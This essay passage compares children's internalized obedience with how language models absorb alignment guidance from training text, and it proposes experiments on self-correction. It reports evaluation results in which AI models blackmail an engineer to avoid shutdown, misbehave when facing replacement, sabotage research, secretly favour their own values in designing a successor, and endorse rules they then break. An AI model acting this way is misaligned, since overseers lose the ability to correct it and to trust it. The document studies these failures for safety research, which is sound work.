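The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska built such a test for small children. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, observed 108 children at 14 months and nearly all of them again at 22, 33 and 45 months. In a laboratory living room, each mother told her child not to touch the very attractive toys on an open shelf, and she enforced the rule for the rest of the session. In another room, she asked the child to tidy up other toys that covered the floor.

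The researchers distinguished two ways of obeying. In committed compliance, the child takes on the mother's aim. The child might look at the shelf, say "no-no toys" and turn away, or move from one pile of toys to the next without being prompted. In situational compliance, the child cooperates only as long as the mother keeps up the pressure. The child might let go of a toy when told to but soon drift back to the shelf. A child who says "no-no toys" has probably taken over the mother's words, much as Vygotsky would have expected.

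Then the mother repeated the rule, gave the child a dull sorting task and went next door for eight minutes. After the first minute, a stranger came in, played with three of the toys for a minute and left. Observers recorded what the child did in every five-second interval. The researchers used restraint during these minutes as a measure of internalization, scoring it higher the less the child played with the toys and the longer the child went without touching them. At 33 and 45 months, they also measured whether the child kept tidying alone.

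Committed compliance predicted how children behaved when alone. At 45 months, its correlation with unsupervised restraint was 0.38 for the forbidden toys and 0.44 for tidying, accounting for 14% and 19% of the variation between children. None of the 24 correlations between situational compliance and internalization across the four ages was significantly positive, and two were significantly negative. Two children who both obey while their mother is in the room can therefore behave quite differently once she leaves.

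The restraint was also narrow. Children who willingly left the toys alone at 45 months were hardly more likely to tidy without supervision (0.12), and children who tidied willingly were no better at resisting the toys (0.04). Under the definition of internalized regulation used here, these children kept regulating themselves without the tutor but did much less well at carrying this over to other tasks. The mother had also repeated her rule just before she left, which gave them a fresh cue.

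### What the mother's manner had to do with it

Kochanska and colleagues scored how much force the mothers used, from a firm voice or taking a toy away to threats and slaps. At 45 months, forceful control correlated at −0.42 with committed compliance and at −0.32 with restraint around the toys. But in an analysis that combined all the ages and included both force and committed compliance, compliance still predicted restraint and force did not improve the prediction. The study doesn't show whether force reduces restraint by making children less willing to comply, or whether unwilling children lead their mothers to use more force.

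Temperament is another possible cause. Fearful children showed more committed compliance with the ban on toys but not with tidying, so some of them may have stayed away from the shelf out of caution, whether or not their mother was there.

A warm relationship also seems to matter. *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance to Requests* (1995) describes 103 mothers and their children aged 26 to 41 months. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, Kochanska and Aksan report that toddlers' committed compliance predicted their internalization at preschool age, while situational compliance did not. How much toddlers and mothers enjoyed each other's company also predicted some of the measures.

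These scores measured force and warmth, not the reasons mothers gave, so none of this shows that explaining a rule works better than stating it. It does show why obedience under supervision is poor evidence of restraint. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a review that pools many studies, similarly distinguishes willing from coerced compliance and warns that a child's intention can be hard to judge. Researchers also can't randomly assign children to different upbringings the way they can assign models to different reading.

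### Stories about well-behaved machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether discussion of AI in a model's training text affects how the model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well in one model's set or badly in the other's.

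The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two options each. One option was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users intend. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

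| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples lasted through post-training. After both models received the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining worked almost as well.

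These are large effects from reading alone, but the models only had to pick an answer. Nothing in the test rewarded the wrong choice, and the remaining questions were still the same type as the documents. A comparable test for Kochanska's children would be to read them hundreds of stories about children who leave toys alone, then ask them what a good child does. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for more realistic tests.

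OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes such tests. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on roughly 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI. They trained a second copy on the documents about badly behaved AI and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

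On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In conversation, the difference between good and bad examples mostly disappeared, with the first two copies scoring about the same on five of seven tests. The copy that had read about well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. The average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly in tests of action, where the models could secretly break rules or cheat on programming problems that had no honest solution.

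The reading made less difference as the tests moved from choosing an answer towards acting. On every conversational test except blackmail, the models' conduct also improved during reinforcement learning, even though that training was not aimed at conduct. Practice again seems to have helped in ways that reading did not when the training was aimed at conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered and under pressure from people trying to make the model misbehave.

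### Reflections in the first person

The stories describe what some other AI did, whereas Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put the guidance in the first person. They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI should behave, and had another model write short reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each reflection said what "I" think of the passage in light of the constitution. A special marker introduced each reflection, and the same marker introduced the assistant's replies in post-training.

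A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Training on them only at the end of pretraining produced no such improvement. This conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late work nearly as well. The difference may come from the type of text, the models or the questions.

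In a smaller version of the experiment, a model trained on third-person reflections picked the option that followed the constitution about as often as an ordinary model did. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model also learned from text with first-person thoughts, though they did not test third-person ones. A text in which "I" judge something may be easier for a model to connect with its own replies than a text about what someone else ought to do.

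However, the reflections reduced risky choices only if the replies used in post-training expressed the same character, a step that Minder and colleagues call "persona binding". Their dilemmas also measured which option the model assigned a higher probability, not what it did. Small models often hedge or refuse when asked to answer such questions freely.

### Rules, examples and reasons

Developers increasingly give models reasons as well as rules. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why its model Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic explains, for example, that Claude should generally put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement for now because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. In *An updated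 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI similarly organized its guidance around five values, including honesty and care. It dropped much of the detailed advice on style because more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

Some experiments support this approach. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Claude acts as an agent in a fictional company. Claude might learn, for example, that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The tests examine how Claude acts under temptation, although the people in them are fictional.

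Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The explanations probably made most of the difference, since both sets showed the right action and the gap was similar when the sets were the same size.

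A third set worked about as well with far less text, even though it contained no temptations for the AI. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training a model to advise other people therefore improved its own conduct, whereas the model that Wang and colleagues trained to criticize others' solutions remained poor at judging its own. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When Claude did not rewrite each reply to fit the constitution as a final step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no training. In all three sets, the model learned to write the assistant's replies, so the training was closer to practice than to reading.

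Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and a similar benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's documents did not have this effect on behavior, perhaps because they described scenarios without explaining what a particular model should value and why. But Kutasov and colleagues also included some safety training, which OpenAI left out, so the documents may need later training examples to affect behavior.

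Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how training on explanations and training on examples might combine. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on the same examples of these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Since the examples were identical, the explanations must have determined what each copy learned from them.

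These were stated preferences, but Li and colleagues also tested conduct, using a simulated email agent that discovers it may be replaced. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misconduct fell from 68% to 5% after it was trained on documents explaining how it should think about its own replacement, then on examples of good conversations. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced misconduct nearly as much. A similar model did nearly as well without the documents when given enough examples that included reasoning.

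One experiment compared two versions of the same five rules, equal in length, one with explanations and the other with many additional subrules. Both reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing a model from twisting a rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. Detailed rules still worked better than some defenders of explanation might expect.

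### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

A model can also learn the guidance thoroughly and still not follow it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits it was meant to have. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most tests of conduct. In one attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, it learned to ask without learning when to do so, and began asking for clarification even about "What is 1+1?"

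Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) present the starkest case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under a document called the Charter, each run goes to the qualified crew that has had the least work, whatever it charges. A dispatcher interested only in profit would pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, first on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the Charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit led to the same choice.

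When profit and the Charter later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to show a dispatcher choosing profit over the Charter, the rate fell to 13%. Yet the two models described and endorsed the Charter about equally often in conversation, so a test of stated views would have missed the change.

Another model, after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew. The result is a lot like Ryle persuading himself to smoke less while lighting his pipe, though the model may have forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

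Even without conflicting examples, the rules carried over only partly. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% when it had not been trained on the Charter. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

These clauses are mostly procedures for breaking ties, so understanding one helps little with the next. A model might carry over a principle such as honesty more easily. Baines and colleagues also note that leading developers may have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, developers' training data surely contains some examples that reward the wrong thing, and 2% is a small share.

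### A standard or a part to play

The successes may show that the model takes a standard from the text and applies it to its own decisions. They may instead show that the model learns from the text what sort of character an AI assistant is, and writes what that character would do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a version of the second interpretation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

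Whether the model is applying a standard or portraying a character, it should behave well in situations like those in the documents. The predictions differ when the situation looks unfamiliar. If the model applies a standard, it should show restraint wherever the standard is relevant, whatever the setting or its own name. If it is portraying a character, its restraint should depend on whether that character still fits the situation, and a prompt that reads like the start of a thriller may suit a different one. Portrayal can still produce good conduct in many new situations, because a model that takes the Assistant to be a decent person can work out what a decent person would do in cases the documents never mention.

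Some of the evidence fits portrayal well. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the temptation and any standard that applied to it were the same. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The documents may have taught them about Claude without fully leading them to identify as Claude.

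Portrayal also helps explain why 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens. Suppose reading about the Charter puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that a dispatcher follows it. Examples that fit both motives leave the odds unchanged. But if a Charter-follower breaks the rules for profit 1% of the time and a profit-seeker does so 99% of the time, each example of such rule-breaking multiplies the odds that the dispatcher is a profit-seeker by 99. After two, those odds are nearly 10 to 1. A learner who held the Charter as a standard could have treated the same examples as lapses. However, training on the examples also directly raises the probability of choosing the cheap crew, so the model need not have inferred anything about character.

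Other results are hard to explain by portrayal, because models that simply took on the characters they had read about should have behaved worse after reading about badly behaved AI. In OpenAI's conversational tests, the model behaved as well or better with these documents than with none. Tice and colleagues' model that had read about bad AI also chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary one after post-training. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make questions of good conduct more salient to the model. Stories about misconduct may also convey the standard by showing what violates it.

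When Minder and colleagues replaced the marker that introduces the assistant with a plain word, their models became much easier to talk into harmful replies, but their choices in moral dilemmas barely changed. The models' refusals seem to have depended on the marker, while the preferences behind their moral choices did not. This is modest evidence that the models had a standard of conduct, since they were still only choosing between written options.

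A model might also recognize that developers had written the stories to influence it. The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that this could produce a character that deeply mistrusts its creators. A reply proposes telling the model what the stories are for. It cites tests in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned.

The two readings are less opposed than they look, because children's restraint may also depend on who they think they are. Kochanska's *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* tested whether willing obedience shapes a child's view of themselves as good or bad, which then guides what the child does. Among 74 children aged 56 months, the results supported this only for boys, and only for obeying prohibitions. If a boy leaves the toys alone because he thinks of himself as someone who doesn't touch them,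 he has both a standard and a character. But he is still the same boy when his mother leaves the room, whereas a new name in the prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4's behavior.

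## Tests that could separate regulation from its description

No experiment described so far trained identical models on tutoring transcripts and on matched alternatives, then recorded how each model responded to its own mistakes. Researchers could do this with small models trained from scratch. Each model would be trained on the same ordinary text, plus an equal amount of text in one of five forms. The table shows how the 7 × 8 lesson would look in each form.

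| Copy | Additional training text |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The pupil writes 54 and the tutor asks, "What is 7 × 7?" |
| Monologue | One writer explains that people sometimes answer 54, but that 7 × 7 is 49 and one more 7 makes 56 |
| Swapped replies | The pupil writes 54 and gets the reply that a tutor gave to a different mistake |
| First person | One writer puts 54, notices the mistake, works from 49 to 56 and carries on |
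| Recipient | The model writes its own answer and a tutor replies to it |

### Matching the texts

If the copy trained on transcripts corrects itself better than the copy trained on monologues, training on two speakers probably helps. The comparison is fair only if both copies are trained on the same facts in the same number of tokens, which is hard to arrange. When Akter and colleagues turned 4 billion tokens of web pages into conversations in seven styles, they got 43 billion tokens, including explanations the pages had lacked.

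It is safer to rewrite each tutoring transcript as a monologue that keeps every fact, wrong answer and step. The monologues will usually be shorter, so researchers should run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of lessons and once with the monologues repeated until the token counts match. If the model trained on transcripts does better only when it has more text, the amount of text is the likely reason.

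The training texts should also contain similar numbers of correction markers, because a copy of the model trained on ten times as many instances of "Wait" may simply write it more often. First-person solutions will tend to contain the most markers, so researchers could write half of these solutions without any, as in "7 × 8 = 54. 7 × 7 is 49, so 7 × 8 = 56."

These solutions can be easy to produce. Ye and colleagues took a correct solution, inserted one of its later steps too early as a fake mistake, and followed it with the right step. This worked nearly as well as carefully designed mistakes. Comparing the first-person and transcript copies would test whether it matters that the writer who made the mistake also repairs it.

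### Swapping the tutor's replies

The swapped-reply copy moves replies from one lesson to another to test whether a reader benefits from contingency, the fit between a tutor's reply and what the learner just did. It is the easiest copy to match to the original because the swap barely changes the total tokens, facts and markers.

Researchers should swap tutor replies between pupils who got the same problem wrong in different ways. If the replies come from unrelated problems, a tutor may ask about 6 × 9 after a mistake in 7 × 8, and the model can learn to ignore tutors. With the closer swap, a pupil who added 7 and 8 and wrote 15 would hear "What is 7 × 7?" The swap has to include the rest of the exchange, or the pupil's next answer won't match the tutor's question. The later line "I had 54" would also have to become "my first answer was wrong", so that it fits the pupil who wrote 15.

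Swapping tutors' replies among pupils who made different mistakes removes the fit between reply and mistake, but the transcript still shows that a mistake occurred. A stronger version would also swap replies between pupils with right and wrong answers, so that tutors question some correct work. If only the stronger swap makes the trained models worse, then models learn from transcripts which answers get corrected, but gain little from how the correction fits the mistake.

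Two published experiments swapped reasoning between problems. In one, *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained 500-million-parameter models to write out the steps of a search before giving a path through a maze. Models trained on mazes paired with search steps from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the right steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

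Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got a different result with the type of word problem that Ye and colleagues used. On problems with up to 15 operations, models trained on correct reasoning got 100% right and models trained on swapped reasoning got 81.7%. The latter solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15. On problems with 20 operations, longer than any in training, models trained on correct reasoning scored 83.3% and models trained on swapped reasoning scored 16.5%, close to the roughly 15% that a model would score by always answering zero.

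The results may differ because a model can find a path without using the steps it has written, while a long calculation depends on earlier results. Either way, a test of easy problems could hide most of the damage from a swap. Both experiments also swapped whole solutions by a single writer, so they don't show whether a model gains from reading replies that fit somebody else's mistake.

### What makes a model a recipient

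Suppose one copy of a model attempts a problem, a tutor replies to what it wrote, and the copy trains on the exchange. A second, identical copy trains on the same exchange without having taken part in it. If both train by predicting the next token, they receive the same updates and remain identical.

Receiving tutoring can therefore make a difference for a model because the replies may fit its own mistakes, or because training may treat its own attempts differently, for example by rewarding successful ones.

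To test whether it matters that lessons fit the learner, researchers could tutor two models that started from different random weights and so make somewhat different mistakes. If the mistakes are nearly the same, the researchers could first train the models on different kinds of arithmetic. After the tutoring, one copy of each model would train on the lessons that model received, and another copy would train on the lessons the other model received. This resembles the yoked control with babbling infants. To test whether rewards matter, one more copy would train on its own model's lessons and also receive a reward for each successful attempt.

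In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024), Ma, Wang and Chai ran the closest published experiment, training small models in four ways. The first used only text prediction. The other three also used every fourth training step for practice, in which a scoring model rated continuations of a sentence's first five tokens. The models learned from their own continuations in one version, from a teacher model's in another, and from both in the third.

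The researchers measured how many training steps each model took to get halfway from its worst to its best predictions of common words. On a collection of text chosen to resemble what children hear and read, the approximate results were

- 870 steps with text alone;
- 790 with the model's own attempts;
- 400 with the teacher's continuations;
- 130 with both.

Attempts seem to have been most useful when combined with a teacher. But the combination only made learning faster, and the models ended up with vocabularies of about the same size. The teacher had also trained for ten times as many steps as its students, so part of the gain may have come from what it already knew. More importantly here, the teacher continued the same five opening tokens without responding to the student's attempt, so its help was not contingent. The experiment also measured how well models predicted words, not whether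 they corrected mistakes.

### Six measurements

Once training is over, the researchers would test every copy in the same six ways:

1. **Uncued correction.** The copy solves new problems without any instruction to check. A program finds the solutions in which it wrote a wrong answer and counts how many it put right before finishing.
2. **False alarms.** The program counts how many right answers the copy changed to wrong ones.
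3. **External and internal errors.** The copy meets the same mistakes in another party's turn and in its own, which gives its blind spot.
4. **Transfer.** The researchers repeat the first two tests on work that no lesson covered, such as converting units.
5. **Persistence.** They repeat them again after the copy has trained on a further stretch of ordinary text, with no tutor in the prompt.
6. **Dependence on the words.** They delete a correction, alter it, or replace it with an irrelevant sentence of equal length, then let the copy continue.

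The first two combine into a single score for regulation: the share of wrong answers put right minus the share of right answers spoiled.

### Two models with the same quiz score

Suppose two copies take these tests, with 1,000 new problems for the parts about their own work. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on how tutoring works | 90% | 90% |
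| Other people's mistakes corrected | 80% | 80% |
| Own solutions containing a correction marker | 106 | 106 |
| Own wrong answers put right without a cue | 10 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Own right answers changed to wrong ones | 40 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Final accuracy | 77.0% | 87.4% |

Model A corrects 5% of its wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong, so its regulation score is zero. These changes reduce its number of right answers from 800 to 770. Model B corrects 45% of its wrong answers and makes 2% of its right ones wrong, so its score is 43 percentage points.

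The first three rows don't show this, so developers could easily build a model like A and be pleased with it. *ConvoLearn* (2026) reports that 31 certified teachers rated a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on tutoring dialogues about as highly as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (averages of 3.49 and 3.56 out of 5). Evidently, a small model can learn to write the tutor's part with fairly little training, but the teachers had no reason to look at how it handled its own mistakes.

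Telling A to check its answers would help explain the difference. If it then corrects 90 of its 200 wrong answers and still changes few right answers to wrong ones, it has the skills but doesn't use them unprompted. If it still corrects only 10, it can describe checking and correct other people's mistakes but can't find its own, even when asked.

The researchers delete the correction from each of B's 90 repaired solutions. Suppose B then goes back to the wrong answer in 75 of them, but in only 70 when an irrelevant sentence replaces the correction. Then 70 repairs depended on the correction's content, 5 needed only the extra computation, and B would have made the other 15 anyway.

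Which hypothesis these results support depends on how the two copies were trained:

- If the transcript copy behaves like B, and the monologue and swapped-reply copies behave like A, reading contingent tutoring is enough.
- If the transcript copy behaves like A and the first-person copy like B, text can teach self-correction, but the writer who made the mistake has to be the one who repairs it.
- If only the recipient behaves like B, models need feedback on their own attempts. The copies that trained on the other model's lessons, and the one that got rewards, would show which part of the feedback matters.

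The third result leaves open whether transcripts taught the parts of self-correction or only a description of it. The researchers could test this by giving every copy the same short practice with rewards, as Gandhi and colleagues did with models trained on matched sets of pretraining text. If the transcript copy catches up with B much faster than the swapped-reply copy does, the tutoring text taught it something useful. If it learns no faster than a copy that read no tutoring at all, it probably learned only to describe self-correction.

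The evidence so far makes the second result the most likely, at least for problems whose mistakes the text covers well. Ye and colleagues trained models on text in which a single writer made and repaired each mistake, and the models learned to backtrack.

With 200 wrong answers, chance alone makes a share of 45% uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction. Differences between training runs could be larger, so the researchers should train each copy several times from different starting weights. Ma and colleagues trained each of theirs five times.

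### What could spoil the experiment

The main reason to train a model from scratch is that an existing one has probably already been trained on a great deal of tutoring. Akter and colleagues alone released 138 billion tokens of synthetic conversations in 2024. Starting from an existing model would cost less, however, and very small models trained from scratch may be too weak for the recipient condition. Salhan and colleagues found that models trained on fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or became incoherent in dialogue with a teacher, and that training with rewards did not reliably help.

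The lessons should also make up only part of what a copy reads. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on only dialogue. It was very good at recognizing which line should come next in a conversation, but did worse on most standard language tests. A narrow task makes the experiment easier. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes agents with at most 50 million parameters that learned from scratch, first from records of a larger model's successes and then from rewards for their own actions. The experiment is therefore feasible in a domain like arithmetic, though a null result there might not apply to larger models.

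Models trained on equal numbers of tokens may still receive different amounts of information. In *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model rated a student model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this training could improve the student's storytelling as much as 410 million words of next-word prediction. If only the recipient gets a tutor's scores, it has an advantage over the observers that is unrelated to whose attempts were scored. The observers should therefore see the same scores in their transcripts.

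Test prompts can easily include cues by accident. A request for a second attempt or an added "Wait" is a cue, and a line such as "be careful" or a label announcing the tutor may also act as one. The 7 × 8 lesson itself contains the cue "Check it yourself this time", and a copy trained on many such lines may learn to check only after one of them. The main tests should therefore leave out all such wording, and a separate test should measure how much it helps.

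The next problem is deciding what counts as a correction. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini identify checking and backtracking in their models' solutions, but this may reward solutions just for using the right vocabulary. When Akter and colleagues had a language model score their synthetic conversations, it rated all of them highly, so they gave up on using it as a filter. Tsui's three judge models agreed on 95.0% of 238 samples, but they only had to decide whether a final answer matched the known one.

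A program that has the structure of each problem can check reasoning more safely than a language model acting as a judge. Puduppully and colleagues' program checks that each step uses the right quantities and does the arithmetic correctly. On their hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers from models trained only on correct reasoning came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions had the right form and correct arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. For example, a model might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still get the right answer because both are 21. A reader or a language model judge could easily miss this.

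A correction rate can also mislead if it combines different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 careless slips and 100 mistakes from ignorance, and corrects 60 of the slips and none of the others. Its correction rate is 30%. Better training then reduces the slips to 20, of which it corrects 12. The rate falls to 10%, although the model still corrects 60% of its slips and makes far fewer of them. Researchers should compare copies on mistakes of the same kind and difficulty, and report how many mistakes each copy made.

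An average over all steps can also hide failure on the few that are wrong. Ye and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for detecting premature steps, averaged over all steps, but their method detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes.

### Asking the model about itself

Planted mistakes avoid the selection problem, because every copy faces the same ones, but a model may be able to tell that it didn't make them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked, Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but added the internal pattern for "bread" to Claude's activity before the planted word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Some models evidently use their earlier activity to decide whether a word was theirs. The six measurements therefore need natural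 mistakes as well as planted ones.

Researchers can't establish whether a model noticed a mistake just by asking it. Lindsey points out that training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can talk like someone who introspects without doing so. Lindsey therefore counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, could not be inferred from the model's earlier output, and comes from an internal representation of that state. Lindsey's experiments did not directly test the last requirement.

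In the main experiment, Lindsey told models that a "thought" might have been added to their activity, then added the pattern for a concept in some trials. When the pattern was added at the best strength and position, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show introspection, because a model might detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish it from an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, which may be better at this.

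In some experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. In a re-examination of these experiments, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models may not have used any information about that activity.

Other results are mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and others fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it outperformed a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and others found that models' judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, as a minimal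 case of introspection. They reject another model's account of the creative process behind a piece it had written. Someone who had read many interviews with writers could produce a similar account.

These results would add little to the evidence on self-regulation even if they were more consistent. The girl with the stick did not need to examine her own thoughts, because she could see that the stool was too low. A model that rereads its 54 and replaces it with 56 has also regulated its work, although Lindsey's criteria for introspection exclude anything a model could infer from its own output. A model might also truthfully report that it doubted the 54 but still use it to work out the price of seven boxes.
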